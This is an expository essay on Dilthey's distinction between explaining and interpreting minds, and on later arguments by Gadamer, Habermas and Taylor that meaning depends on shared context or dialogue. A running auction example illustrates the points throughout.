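# Interpretation and explanation in understanding minds: Dilthey's distinction and the claim that meaning needs other people

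## Explaining a mind and interpreting it

People make sense of one another in at least two ways. They look for the causes of what someone did, as they would with a flood or a fever, and they work out what someone meant, as they would with a sentence. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) used roughly this distinction to separate the natural sciences from the human sciences. Some later philosophers argued that meaning, or even a person's own experience, can be understood only in conversation with other people. Their opponents reply that interpreting someone is just another way of finding causes, or that people know their own experience from within, without anyone's help.

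At an auction, a man raises his right hand just after the auctioneer calls four hundred pounds for an old clock. A physiologist can explain the movement by describing how nerve cells in his motor cortex fired, the signal ran down the spinal cord and out to the shoulder, and the muscles there contracted and lifted the arm. However detailed her account, it would leave out the fact that he made a bid.

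A raised hand during an auction is a bid because the rules of auctions make it an offer to buy at the price called. A man can use the same muscles to lift the same arm when he stretches or hails a waiter, without making a bid. A buyer can also bid by nodding or by clicking a button in another country. Sorting these events by muscle movement would therefore give quite different groups from sorting them by what people were doing.

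Knowing that he bid doesn't tell us why he bid, what he cared about, or what it was like for him. Why he bid is a question about his reasoning. Perhaps he thinks a dealer would give six hundred for the clock, so four hundred is cheap. What he cared about is a question about his values. He may want only the profit, or the clock may have stood in his grandmother's hall, or he may hate losing to the man across the aisle. What it was like for him is a question about his experience, including his dry mouth and the lurch he felt when the auctioneer looked at him. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. His accountant, for example, might understand all of his reasoning without knowing how it felt to bid.

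### The terms

In this debate, explanation (*Erklären* in German) means giving an account of why something happened that cites causes, mechanisms or laws. Interpretation means working out what an action, utterance or work means in its context. It aims at understanding (*Verstehen*), the grasp of that meaning, but can fail to reach it. A woman who thinks a man is waving to her, when he is waving to someone else, has interpreted his raised hand but misunderstood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, named for the study of interpretation, therefore describes understanding as a "success" of interpretation.

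The content of a thought or sentence is its subject and the claim made about that subject. The man's belief that the clock would fetch six hundred is about the clock, and it can be false. The nerve activity that goes with the belief has a location in his head, a strength and a duration. What makes that activity a belief about a clock is a further question.

A reason is a consideration in light of which a person believes or does something. If a wasp had stung the man's elbow and made his arm shoot up, the sting would have caused the movement but would not have been his reason for it. Whether reasons are themselves a kind of cause is one of the main disputes in the field. A value is what a person treats as worth having or doing. A single choice is poor evidence of a person's values, since the man would have raised his hand whether his reason was the profit, the grandmother or the rival.

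An expression is anything public in which a mind shows itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), Dilthey counted casual gestures and observable deeds as expressions, along with speech, writing and works of art. At the auction, the man's raised hand is an expression he wants the auctioneer to see. His jaw tightening when the rival bids four hundred and fifty is also an expression, though he would rather hide it.

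Last, "intersubjective" can mean either shared between people or dependent on relations between them. Two people can share a belief about the rain that either could have formed alone, but a debt requires a debtor and a creditor. Bidding seems more like a debt, because someone who raises a hand alone in a locked room has not bid for anything.

### Mill's proposal and Droysen's contrast

In *On the Logic of the Moral Sciences*, the sixth and last book of *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a classic statement of the programme of explaining minds as scientists explain the rest of nature. By "moral sciences" he meant what people now call the human sciences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806-73)* (1998) notes that he practised the whole range of them, and that his contemporaries knew him mainly as a political economist.

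Mill began from the view that nobody can lay down scientific method in advance. Investigators first solve some easy problems by natural sagacity, then look back at how they did it and adapt the procedure to harder cases. By his day, in his view, every field had done this except the study of human beings. Even there, students of the body had established many truths that no informed person doubted, but students of mind and society had no comparable body of agreed truths. His remedy was to adapt the methods generally accepted in other fields to this harder subject. He saw that the project would fail if human actions did not follow invariable laws as other natural events do, and he answered that objection in the next chapter.

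Mill interpreted "the methods of physical science" broadly, as the headings of the later chapters show. He held that a science need not be exact, that experiments are impossible in the study of society, and that observation and experiment cannot establish the laws by which character forms, which an investigator must reach by deduction. The general idea was older than Mill. In *The Idea of History*, the British philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood describes a proposal to observe how minds behave under given circumstances and then establish the laws that govern them, and he traces it back to the seventeenth century.

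An investigator of this school could do useful work in the saleroom. She would note the price, the number of rivals and how often each buyer had already lost that day, and look for regularities in who raises a hand and when. Economists do something similar. But she would have to record bids, so before counting anything she would need to distinguish them from waves and stretches. For Mill's programme to succeed, that first step must belong to the same science as the rest.

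In *Grundriss der Historik* (translated into English in 1893 as *Outline of the principles of history*), the German historian Johann Gustav Droysen distinguished three scientific methods by their aims. The speculative method of philosophy and theology aims to know (*erkennen*), the method of physics to explain (*erklären*), and the method of history to understand (*verstehen*). Droysen began lecturing on historical method in 1857 and first had the outline printed for his students in 1858. In the preface to a later edition, he remarked that he did not look for the essence of history in what had first made natural science so successful. One of the essays he printed with the outline was a response to Henry Thomas Buckle, the English historian who wanted to base history on general laws.

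Droysen held that historians can understand the people they study because both are the same sort of being. People express their inner life in forms that others can perceive, and perceiving these stirs a similar process in the perceiver. Someone who hears a cry of fear, for example, feels the fear in it. He thought we can understand plants, animals and stones only in part.

This explains how we understand the cry better than how we understand the bid. A visitor from a society without auctions shares the bidder's human nature and would probably notice his nervousness, but would not know that he had just offered four hundred pounds. The bid is easier to explain with Droysen's second idea, that people understand others and are understood only as members of communities such as a family, a people, a state or a religion. Likeness of nature and membership of a common world are different grounds for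 interpretation, and much of the later argument is about how much interpretation each can support.

Droysen kept a place for causes in the historian's work. He compared that work to an analysis of walking, which combines the mechanism of the limbs, the tension of the muscles as the ground varies, the will that moves the body and the purpose of the walk. He thought it was a doctrinaire mistake to treat any one of these as the whole explanation. The raised hand also involves a mechanism, muscles, a will and a purpose.

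### Four claims

Writers in this tradition often move from "minds need interpreting" to "nobody can understand a person without talking to him" as if the second were just a fuller statement of the first. That move involves at least four claims, and a reader can accept the earlier ones without accepting the later ones.

The mildest claim is that minds call for interpretation as well as explanation. Even with the full physiology of the raised arm, someone still has to work out what the man was doing and why. The claim doesn't specify how to do this, so an interpreter could work alone from a film of the auction and never speak to anyone. It also leaves open whether interpretation is itself an unusual kind of causal explanation.

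A different claim is that meaning depends on a shared context. On this view, the man's gesture is a bid, and perhaps his thought is about bidding, only because he shares practices and a language with other people. Someone can accept that minds need interpreting but reject this claim. A philosopher who holds that the content of a thought depends entirely on what goes on inside the thinker's head will say that the interpreter uses shared customs as clues to content that was already fixed without them. Someone can also accept that meaning depends on context without giving conversation a special role. A historian who has learned the rules of Roman auctions can understand a bid made two thousand years ago without talking to anyone who was there.

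The claim is that other people can understand someone's experience only through dialogue, meaning here an exchange in which each side can question, answer and correct the other. Taken strictly, this rules out the film of the auction. It also rules out the man's diary, because a diary cannot answer a question its reader thinks of later. If the claim is true of all experience, historians do not understand what anything was like for the dead, and Droysen was wrong about a large part of his own profession. A defender can soften the claim by arguing that a reader and a text do in some sense question each other, but this needs an argument because it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "dialogue".

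The most surprising claim is that a person can understand even his own experience only through dialogue, so the bidder needs others to find out about himself. Either this claim or the previous one could be true without the other. The bidder might know perfectly well what the moment was like, while others could learn it only by asking him. Or a friend across the room might see at a glance that he is bidding out of rivalry, while he discovers it only when she suggests it to him over lunch. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

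### Having an experience and understanding it

The claim about self-understanding concerns understanding an experience, which is different from having it, so it does not imply that people feel nothing until someone else is involved.

The bidder had a dry mouth and a tight chest at four hundred pounds, whether or not he had a word for them. If he thought about them, he may have taken them for worry about the money. Driving home, he realises that he never worried about the money and that he could not bear to see the clock go to the man across the aisle. He had the experience in the saleroom but understood it, if he is now right, only later. Someone can also understand an experience without having had it. A friend who has never been to an auction may understand his nerves quite well from what he tells her, though some philosophers would say she is missing something that no description can give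 her.

Dilthey's term for having an experience was reflexive awareness (*Innewerden*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as the way things are present to a person before he reflects on them or treats them as objects separate from himself. In an essay of 1900, Dilthey wrote that this awareness alone can never make a person conscious of his own individuality, and that such consciousness comes only "through a comparison of myself with others".

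Dilthey's claim about comparison is strong, but much weaker than the claim about dialogue. The bidder can compare himself with others by watching them or reading novels, without anyone answering him. He might notice that the woman beside him shrugged when she was outbid, and conclude that he minds losing more than most people do. Anyone who argues from Dilthey's comparison to the need for dialogue has to show what the other person's answers and corrections add.

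### The claim about instruments

Some people conclude from this that no instrument observes reasoning or values directly. A scanner measures changes in blood flow and an electrode measures voltage. On their view, neither detects that the man thought the clock was cheap or that he could not stand his rival.

Whether that is true depends in part on which of the four claims holds. If minds need interpreting, someone must interpret the scanner's output before anyone can learn from it what the man thought, which leaves open whether the scanner differs in this from other instruments. If meaning depends on a shared context, a complete record of one man's brain might leave out part of what makes his thought the thought it is. The two claims about dialogue concern experience. They bear on reasoning and values only if these too become intelligible through dialogue alone, which needs a separate argument.

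The rest depends on the word "directly", which could mean without inference, without the person's own testimony, or without first matching the readings to known cases. Mill wrote in a section heading that a great part of what seems observation is really inference. If he was right, and "directly" means without inference, then very few instruments let us observe anything directly, and the claim would be true of the man's values for much the same reason that it is true of the room's temperature.

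## Dilthey's case that minds are understood through their expressions

Dilthey began closer to Mill than his reputation suggests. In his inaugural lecture at Basel in 1867, he wanted philosophy to find the laws of social, intellectual and moral life, and for another twenty years he hoped to explain the human sciences' subject matter by laws. In 1887 he proposed three laws of poetic imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these laws say that a poet drops the parts of an image that no longer matter to him, intensifies others, and completes the image from everything he has lived through. The third law was hard to apply because it required knowledge of the poet's whole life, which had been shaped by a society with a history. Dilthey then backed away from purely psychological explanation, though he had begun to mark its limits a few years earlier.

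### Physics as an abstraction

In *Introduction to the Human Sciences* (1883), Dilthey argued that physicists find laws of nature because they leave so much out. He called their world of atoms, ether and vibrations a "calculated and highly artificial abstraction" from what people experience, which includes feeling and willing as well as perceiving. Someone who pushes at a locked door feels it resist before forming any theory of what is behind it. Dilthey thought people first learn from such resistance that there is a world apart from them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dilthey, Wilhelm (1833–1911)* (1998), he concluded that elementary particles and mechanical laws may be useful to scientists, but that their usefulness doesn't make them more real than the purposes a historian describes.

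Dilthey recommended that students of human life practise analysis instead of abstraction. Abstraction picks out one fact and disregards the rest, while analysis tries to account for most of the facts of a complex whole. The physiologist at the auction abstracts when she follows the nerve signal to the shoulder, and so does an economist who writes down only the price. An analyst would consider the price together with the rules of the sale, the man's savings and his dislike of the buyer across the aisle. The drawback is that an explanation that connects more facts applies to fewer cases. Dilthey thought there might be causal laws of economic growth or of literary development, but no law of human progress as a whole.

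Dilthey's 1883 argument showed that the physiologist's description is incomplete, but everything she omits might still depend entirely on the mechanism she describes. A trace of changing air pressure likewise leaves out the melody a band played, but it is enough to determine which melody it was.

### Mental life as a connected whole

In "Ideas for a Descriptive and Analytic Psychology" (1894), Dilthey criticized psychology that builds mental life out of simple parts. Such a psychologist might say that the bidder had a sensation of sound when the auctioneer called four hundred, an image of the clock and a twinge of displeasure at the sight of his rival, and that laws of association joined these into a wish to bid. Dilthey objected that nobody experiences these parts separately. The psychologist assumes them, and must then assume laws to put them back together. In lived experience, the connections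 are there from the start. Almost every moment contains some perceiving or imagining, some feeling and some willing, and things matter to a person only through feeling. The bidder therefore sees the clock from the start as something that matters to him.

Dilthey distinguishes explanation from understanding in this essay. He wrote that explaining uses only the intellect, while understanding uses all the powers of the mind together. Someone who has never minded losing would therefore find it hard to understand the bidder.

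Hermann Ebbinghaus, a psychologist known for his experiments on memory, wrote a long review of the essay. He argued that Dilthey relied on hypotheses too, and that descriptive psychology therefore differed very little from the explanatory kind. Dilthey replied that he had never wanted to ban hypotheses from psychology, only to keep them out of its descriptive foundation.

Ebbinghaus's objection is hard to dismiss. If the bidder had experienced his dry mouth as connected with his rival all along, it is odd that he first attributed it to worry about money. Dilthey could reply that the bidder felt from the start that the nerves, the clock and the rival were connected, and was mistaken only about how. But a psychologist mainly wants to know how they are connected, and the bidder had to try one account and replace it with a better one to find that out.

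Dilthey had once said something similar about texts. In *Dilthey's Significance for Hermeneutics*, the philosopher Michael Forster quotes an 1860 work in which Dilthey says that interpretation starts from a flexible hypothesis that the interpreter gradually narrows. Forster notes that in his later writings Dilthey associated hypotheses only with natural science.

Another challenge came from the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, who in an 1894 lecture proposed dividing the sciences by what they look for. Natural sciences seek laws, which he called "nomothetic", and historical sciences describe unique individuals and events, which he called "idiographic". Because psychologists seek laws, Windelband counted psychology as a natural science and thought it had no real relevance to history. On this view, a psychologist might explain why people bid too much and a biographer would describe a particular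 man bidding on a particular afternoon, but neither would need the other's work.

Dilthey answered that the sciences don't divide so neatly. Linguists and economists look for laws, and many natural scientists study individual cases, as a geologist does when she reconstructs a single eruption. He also argued that a single fact means little apart from regularities. A biographer who records a bid of four hundred pounds for a clock has to know what such clocks usually fetch before she can tell whether the bidder was shrewd or reckless. This is a good argument against dividing whole disciplines, but Windelband can still say that seeking laws and studying individual cases are different aims, even when the same scholar pursues both.

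### From inner awareness to outward signs

In *The Rise of Hermeneutics*, Dilthey (1900) gave up the idea, which his 1894 essay might suggest, that a person understands his own mind just by living it. He asked how one person can gain objective knowledge of another who may be very different, and began from the fact that we observe other people only from the outside, through their gestures, sounds and actions. Understanding is the process of getting from these signs to the mental life they express.

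In the English translation, the interpreter "confers" an inside on the signs, as if she put it there herself. The verb in the German original, *Die Entstehung der Hermeneutik*, is *erkennen*, which means to recognise or come to know. Dilthey's argument depends on the German sense, because if the auctioneer merely conferred a wish to buy on a man who was stretching, he would have discovered nothing about the man.

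By this definition, people don't, strictly speaking, understand their own states just by having them. Dilthey called it figurative to use "understand" that way. When someone says "I don't understand how I could have done that", he may mean that his own deed now seems to him like a stranger's and that he can't interpret it. The bidder could say this the next morning, looking at the receipt.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2008 entry, Dilthey held that self-understanding "can only come from without". The current entry says that it "must also be mediated from without", which leaves a role for inner experience. The later wording fits the essay better, because Dilthey set the analysis of understanding beside the analysis of inner experience and said that the two together show what the human sciences can know. The comparison with others that a person needs to grasp his own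 individuality therefore adds to his awareness of himself and doesn't replace it.

Dilthey reserved the word "interpretation" for the rule-guided study of lasting expressions, which is more disciplined than everyday understanding. At an auction, a raised hand is gone in a second, and the auctioneer cares only whether it was a bid. A film of the sale or a letter about it allows someone to go back and check. Dilthey rated writing highest because he thought only language expresses inner life completely. He distrusted deeds because we can mistake the motives of people in history, and those people can themselves spread mistaken accounts. He made an exception for the works of great poets and philosophers, which he claimed are always true expressions of their authors' minds. This claim is hard to accept, since many good poems flattered a patron.

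Interpreting even a fixed text is circular, because the interpreter has to understand the whole from its parts but can't fully understand a part without the whole. Dilthey took a practical remedy from Friedrich Schleiermacher, the theologian whose biography he wrote. Schleiermacher would first survey the work quickly to form a provisional idea of the whole, then interpret the details. The process has no natural end, and Dilthey accepted that all understanding remains partial.

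### The bid in a shared world

In *The Formation of the Historical World in the Human Sciences* (1910) and related drafts, Dilthey turned to what makes expressions intelligible. He took over Hegel's term "objective spirit" for the customs, language and institutions that give visible form to people's common life. Hegel had limited the term to law, economics and politics, but Dilthey extended it to the sciences, art, religion and philosophy, and to ordinary things such as the arrangement of chairs in a room. A child who grows up among such things learns their purpose long before anyone could explain it. A visitor who sees rows of chairs facing a rostrum understands that someone is about to address a crowd.

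This changed Dilthey's view of what an expression expresses. In 1900 he had tried to find the mental process behind the signs. Now he pointed out that the meaning of a state's statutes isn't any legislator's state of mind, and that the structure of a play is separable from what went on in the author who created it. Similarly, if the man raised his hand on purpose, he bid four hundred pounds even if he was thinking about his dinner.

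Dilthey sorted expressions, or "manifestations of life", into three classes. The first contains concepts, judgments and larger structures of thought. "Two plus two equals four" means the same whoever says it, and reveals nothing about the speaker. The second contains actions. People don't usually act to communicate, but their actions often show what they intend. Someone who picks up a hammer beside boards and nails probably means to build something, and in a large workshop he is probably a carpenter, but an onlooker can tell little more. The third contains expressions of lived experience, such as cries, gestures, self-descriptions and works of art. These reveal the most about a person. Dilthey thought it wrong to call them true or false, and called them truthful or untruthful instead.

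The clerk's entry, "Lot 40, £400", belongs to the first class, and the tightening of the man's jaw belongs to the third. The raised hand is harder to classify because it is an action whose whole purpose is to communicate, and it also makes the offer it announces. Promises, votes and signatures are similar. The scheme works better as a list of three things to look for in an expression, since raising a hand can make an offer, show an intention and betray some eagerness all at once.

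Elementary understanding is the everyday kind, which relies on the link a community has established between an expression and its usual meaning. The auctioneer uses it when he sees the hand and says "four hundred". Higher understanding begins when that link fails because something is ambiguous or doesn't fit. Suppose the man keeps bidding up to seven hundred pounds, although he believes that no dealer would give more than six hundred. The auctioneer still knows what each raised hand means, but a friend who wants to know why the man keeps bidding needs higher understanding.

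Dilthey would advise the friend to look for a wider context before looking into the man's psychology. She might ask whether prices for such clocks have risen, or whether buyers at this saleroom often push each other past the market price. Next she might look at the man's other actions, as a scholar reads a puzzling sentence in light of the chapter, then the book, then the author's other works. She might find, for example, that he let ten other lots go cheaply and fought only when one particular man was bidding. She should turn to claims about his character only if all this fails.

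Dilthey described a further step, which he called re-experiencing. Understanding usually works backwards from the finished expression to its sources, while re-experiencing follows the events forwards as they unfolded. The friend would follow the sale bid by bid and feel the pressure grow, but her experience would not be a copy of the man's. Dilthey said that a reader of a poem relives an experience the poet has given to an imagined speaker, not the one that prompted the poet to write.

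### How an expression can hold more than introspection finds

The boldest claim in these drafts is that an expression of lived experience, the third class, can contain more of someone's mental life than introspection can reveal, because it "draws from depths not illuminated by consciousness". In 1900 Dilthey had endorsed the old maxim that an interpreter should aim to understand an author better than the author understood himself, which he said follows from the theory of unconscious creation.

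Dilthey's account of experience gives some reasons for this view. An experience is linked to others, and a person looking inwards would have to trace those links one at a time. Dilthey used himself as an example. He was tired, had looked through his files, and was worrying about unfinished manuscripts. Trying to grasp this experience in full led him back to memories of other experiences, and from those to more. A person's past also shapes what he notices and values without itself being an object of his attention. And a moment passes as he attends to it, so he is usually inspecting a memory.

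An expression can keep traces of all this. Suppose the bidder writes to his sister that evening to tell her about the clock. He describes it in one line but returns to "that man in the green coat" four times. He didn't choose to give the man more space, and if asked, he would have said the letter was about a clock. His sister can see that it is about the man. He could see this too if he read the letter a week later, and he would then be learning about himself the way others learn about him.

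The example supports the claim that expressions can hold more than their authors notice. It doesn't show that they usually do, or that readers can distinguish what a writer has unintentionally revealed from what they themselves have read into the text. His sister may have thought him a bad loser since they were children, and so might have seen rivalry even in writing that contained none.

### The argument in steps

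Dilthey never set out his mature case as a formal argument. The following is a rough reconstruction from his works of 1894 to 1910.

1. A person's perceiving, feeling and willing come to him already connected, so nobody has to construct mental life out of separate elements.
2. His awareness of this connected life does not by itself show him what is distinctive about it, or bring all of it into view.
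3. Other people have access to it only through his expressions.
4. What an expression means depends on customs, language and institutions that its interpreter shares or can learn.
5. By interpreting expressions in that setting, someone can work back to the mental life of the particular person who produced them, including parts he had overlooked. **(This is the weakest premise.)**
6. An account that cites only causes does not tell anyone what an expression means.

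Therefore people understand minds, including much of their own, by interpreting expressions in a shared context, and causal explanation cannot replace this interpretation.

Premise 5 is in difficulty even on Dilthey's own terms, though more philosophers would dispute premise 6. By 1910 he had separated what an expression means from the state of mind of whoever produced it. The man made an offer under the customs of the saleroom, whether he wanted the profit, his grandmother's clock or the defeat of his rival. Objective spirit therefore supports premise 4 very well but premise 5 only in part. The interpreter can learn more about his state of mind by collecting more expressions, as the friend did, but each has a public meaning compatible with several private ones, so she needs something besides public meaning to decide between them.

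### Forster's criticisms

According to Forster, Dilthey relied on projection to explain how we understand other minds. In drafts for the second volume of the *Introduction*, Dilthey wrote that we understand "only as much of psychic states as we find in ourselves", and that we picture other people's states by strengthening some of our own and weakening others. In 1900, while expounding Schleiermacher, he similarly wrote that people share a general human nature and differ only in degree, so an interpreter can adjust herself until she has re-created a foreign form of life. Forster thinks this badly misreads Schleiermacher, who warned interpreters against reading their own ideas into a text. Projection is also a risky method, because a buyer who bids only for profit will look for a very strong wish for profit in the man who pays seven hundred, and may never think of the grandmother.

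Forster grants that Dilthey reduced the role of psychology in 1910, but thinks he still relied on projection. He divides Dilthey's final theory into three kinds of understanding: an elementary kind, one that goes through social norms, and a higher kind that reaches the individual by projection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes only two. It includes shared customs in the elementary kind, and says the higher kind works by induction and uses psychology only as a last resort. If that is right, Dilthey relied on projection less than Forster says. But premise 5 still applies to the last resort, because that is when the interpreter stops asking what the bids meant and asks about the man.

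Another complaint is that Dilthey had no philosophy of language. He asserted that expressions have meaning but didn't explain how they get it. Schleiermacher had held that thought depends on language and that the meaning of a word lies in its use, but Dilthey dismissed both ideas. If he had kept them, he could have argued that the bidder's thoughts get their content partly from words the bidder shares with everyone else in the room, which would have connected the public meaning more closely to the private thought.

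Forster also charges that Dilthey, though a careful historian in practice, left historical context out of his method. This seems too harsh if higher understanding works as the Stanford entry describes, with the interpreter looking first for social, political and economic settings. Forster's complaint that the method stayed undeveloped is better founded. Dilthey came to think that nobody could develop it very far, because there is "something irrational in all understanding".

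Forster thinks Dilthey's real achievement was to show that interpretation can be scientific. Dilthey treated the meaning of a text as a fact to discover, and he saw that differences between periods and between people make this hard enough that interpreters need rigorous methods. He also saw that the sciences vary in their methods, and that interpreters use induction and comparison just as naturalists do. Hans-Georg Gadamer, the best-known later writer on interpretation, thought Dilthey's mistake was to treat meanings as objective facts.

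### What Dilthey leaves room for

Dilthey did not keep causes out of the study of minds, despite his reputation for doing so. He expected even descriptive psychology to trace causal relationships, and objected only to deriving the whole of mental life from a few assumed elements. He wrote in manuscript notes, which his editors printed with the 1900 essay in *Hermeneutics and the Study of History* (1996), that interpretation and explanation have no fixed boundary and differ only in degree. Nelson (2008), in *Interpreting Practice*, argues that Dilthey's distinction concerns scholars' methods and aims, and doesn't divide reality into two worlds. On this reading, an investigator may ask what caused the bidder's excitement, but she will also want to know what he made of it, because people give meaning to the causes that act on them. One man who notices his heart racing may stop bidding, while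 another may decide that he must really want the clock.

Dilthey also did not deny that people have a reflexive awareness of their own states before they interpret anything. Edmund Husserl, who founded the philosophical study of experience as it appears to the person who has it, later regretted that Ebbinghaus's review had put him off reading Dilthey's 1894 essay.

Conversation has no special place in the argument either. Nelson describes understanding in Dilthey as reciprocal, with each person reaching out towards the other, and says that a one-way grasp of someone might be feeling or knowledge but couldn't be understanding. He adds, though, that even living people may be absent or unable to respond, and that interpretation is then incomplete. Dilthey accepted that limit for all interpretation. He ranked documents above talk because he held that interpretation can reach universally valid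 results only with written remains, which a reader can return to. A reader can reread the letter about the clock long after the bidder and his sister have died. Dilthey worked for decades on the life of Schleiermacher, who died when Dilthey was a baby.

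## The case that understanding requires dialogue

Dilthey ranked a letter above a conversation because a reader can go back to a letter and check it. The later philosophers Hans-Georg Gadamer, Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor thought that an interpreter cannot stand back from her material in this way, but has to take part in what she is trying to understand. They disagreed about what taking part involves, and little of it is ordinary conversation.

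### Gadamer's objection to Dilthey

In *Truth and Method*, first published in German in 1960, Gadamer (1975) complained that Dilthey treated every work as an expression of life. On that approach, the interpreter reads even a philosophical theory as evidence about the mental life of the person and the age that produced it, and never has to ask whether it is true.

For Gadamer, understanding what someone says means coming to an understanding with them about the subject, not getting inside them and reliving their experiences. Suppose the bidder tells his friend that the clock is worth more than six hundred pounds because the maker signed it. If she wonders what in his upbringing makes him believe this, she is studying him. She is in conversation with him, in Gadamer's sense, if she instead goes to look at the signature and asks whether signed clocks fetch more, and she may change her own mind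 about clocks as a result.

Gadamer also doubted Dilthey's account of how people can know history. Dilthey held that they can because they are historical beings who make it. Gadamer replied that this explains at most how someone understands a single life, which one person lived through. Historians also write about subjects such as a nation's fortunes over three centuries, which no one experienced in full, and Dilthey left only sketches of how they could know about these.

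Critics also charge that Dilthey reduced interpretation to a method. Nelson, in *Self-Reflection, Interpretation, and Historical Life in Dilthey*, replies that Dilthey rejected interpretation by rule as inadequate. Dilthey expected historians to use imagination and feeling, and thought they could judge a method only by the results of applying it. He also thought that a person's own standpoint involves other people from the start. Nelson answers the charge about method but not the complaint about truth, because a reader can use a great deal of imagination and still ask only what a theory reveals about its author.

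### Prejudgments, questions and horizons

An interpreter who asks whether a claim is true has to bring her own beliefs to it. Gadamer thought that no interpretation can avoid this. He followed Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who held that human beings are interpreters by nature. Even Schleiermacher's starting point, a provisional idea of the whole text, depends on beliefs the reader already has. Gadamer called such beliefs prejudices, in the old legal sense of a provisional verdict given before the final one. A prejudice in this sense may be true or false. He blamed the Enlightenment for narrowing the word to mean an unfounded belief, and thought that the wish to be rid of all prejudices was itself a prejudice. A reader can only try to notice her prejudices and risk finding that they are false.

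A reader usually notices her assumptions when a text doesn't fit them. In September 1662 the English naval official Samuel Pepys described in his diary a sale of old ships "by candle", in which the last bid before the flame went out won. The buyers hung back at first, then shouted over one another when the candle was about to go out. A modern reader who assumes that an auction ends when nobody will go higher can't make sense of this scene until she gives up that assumption.

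Gadamer took from Collingwood the idea that to understand a statement is to find the question it answers. A buyer at an auction timed by a candle told Pepys that the smoke sinks just as the flame goes out. On its own this is a curious fact about candles, but it makes sense as an answer to the question of how he always managed to bid last.

Collingwood thought that historians work out from people's actions what questions they were trying to answer. His example was the battle of Trafalgar, where historians can infer Admiral Nelson's plan from the course of the battle because the plan worked. In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer objected that events seldom match plans so well. If a man bids for a clock only to make his rival pay more, but wins it for seven hundred pounds, the outcome is a poor guide to his plan. Gadamer similarly argued that a text's meaning generally goes beyond what its author intended.

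He added that a text also raises a question for its reader. Pepys's story might make her ask whether a sale is fair when good timing can beat more money, which people still ask when they lose an online auction in the last second. To understand Pepys properly, she has to think about that question herself, and she then sees both sales differently. Gadamer called this a fusion of horizons, in which neither horizon simply replaces the other. A horizon is roughly everything a person can see and ask about from where they stand.

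Gadamer concluded that no interpretation can be the single correct one, although each has to claim to be correct and all of them are interpretations of the same text. Anyone who agrees with Forster that a text's meaning is a fact to discover will reply that the question about fairness is the reader's and not Pepys's. Gadamer partly answered this objection by allowing that scholars can also reconstruct what an author had in mind, though he called this a different and more limited task. But someone who wants to know what a particular man was thinking when he raised his hand is asking only for that kind of reconstruction.

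### Habermas on weighing reasons

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher and social theorist Habermas gave another argument for taking part. He argued that people who speak seriously make claims they could be asked to defend: that what they say is true, that it is right to say or do it, or that they sincerely mean it. A hearer understands such a claim only if she knows what sort of reasons would support it, and she cannot recognise something as a reason without weighing it.

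Suppose the bidder says that the clock is cheap because it is Tuesday. His friend knows every word, but she can't see how the day affects the price. When he adds that the saleroom halves its fees on Tuesdays, she understands him by seeing that this would be a good reason if it were true. Someone who wrote down only which words followed which would miss the point of the remark.

A historian can follow an astrologer's reasons for telling a king to delay a battle, even if she thinks them all worthless. Habermas could reply that she has still evaluated the reasons and rejected them. She might instead explain how they worked by the astrologer's own standards, without giving her verdict. Habermas allowed for this too, since he accepted that an interpreter may leave her judgment open. But the more often interpreters may do so, the less Habermas's participant differs from a careful observer.

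Habermas's participant also doesn't need anyone to talk to. He described the social scientist as a virtual participant, who considers other people's reasons as if she had to answer them but pursues no aims of her own in their exchange. The bidder's friend could do this with a recording of what the bidder said about Tuesday.

### Taylor on votes, bargains and bids

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), gave an example much like the auction, in which a man votes for a motion by raising his hand at the right moment in a meeting. Political scientists like to study votes because a rule makes the raised hand count as a vote. Votes therefore look like what Taylor called brute data, which nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. If anyone doubts whether the man meant to vote, they can ask him.

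Taylor accepted this up to a point. Once everyone takes an institution for granted, researchers can safely count votes or bids. But he objected that they then cannot study the institution itself, because they cannot learn from brute data what voting is. People who raise their hands are voting only if their separate choices add up to a decision by some rule, such as a simple majority. They must also distinguish valid votes from invalid ones, and real choices from forced ones.

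Distinctions such as that between a free vote and a forced one must already exist in a society before anyone there can vote. A voter may bring his own loyalty to a party and dislike of the chairman to the meeting, but these distinctions are not his private opinions. Taylor therefore held that such meanings are "out there in the practices themselves". He compared them to the rules of chess. Someone who suspends the rule for moving the queen is not playing chess at all.

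He made the same argument about bargaining, which requires separate parties who each pursue their own aims and may walk away. In the traditional Japanese village, according to an account he cited, people made decisions by unanimous agreement. If two sides had formed and each had tried to get the best terms for itself, the villagers would have thought the agreement already broken. They discussed and adjusted their differences, but an observer would have been wrong to call this bargaining, because the villagers had no such practice.

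The raised hand at the auction counts as a bid for similar reasons. A sale depends on distinguishing genuine offers from sham ones, such as a bid by the seller's cousin to push up the price, and buyers who are free to stop from those who are not. A visitor who had grown up without these distinctions might think two bidders were quarrelling over a clock and wonder why nobody stepped in. Recording every movement in the room would not help him understand that they were bidding.

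Taylor's argument strongly supports the claim that meaning depends on a shared context, but gives very little support to the claim that understanding needs dialogue. The visitor has to learn the practice, but could do so by attending sales for a month without speaking. Taylor wrote that outsiders can catch on only by entering a way of life, "if only in imagination".

Taylor did not think that talking would always settle a dispute about meaning. People may disagree, for example, about whether rioters are demanding a hearing, avenging a humiliation, or recovering their dignity. A researcher might give the rioters a list of statements and count how many agree with each, but someone had to interpret the riot to write the list. An interpreter can defend her reading only by appealing to other readings, and if her opponent shares none of them, she cannot persuade him. Taylor concluded that the right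 reply to "I don't understand" is sometimes "change yourself". He thought the better position was the one that lets a person make sense of both sides, but admitted that this argument would persuade only people who already held that position.

### People as their own interpreters

Taylor's other main argument concerns feelings. To recognise shame, a person has to connect it with humiliating situations and with a wish to hide. But hiding out of shame is different from hiding from a man with a gun, and nobody can explain the difference without mentioning shame again. People learn these connections as a set while growing up in a society where others blame and admire them. The terms in which someone understands his own situation are therefore part of what he feels, which is why Taylor called man a "self-interpreting animal".

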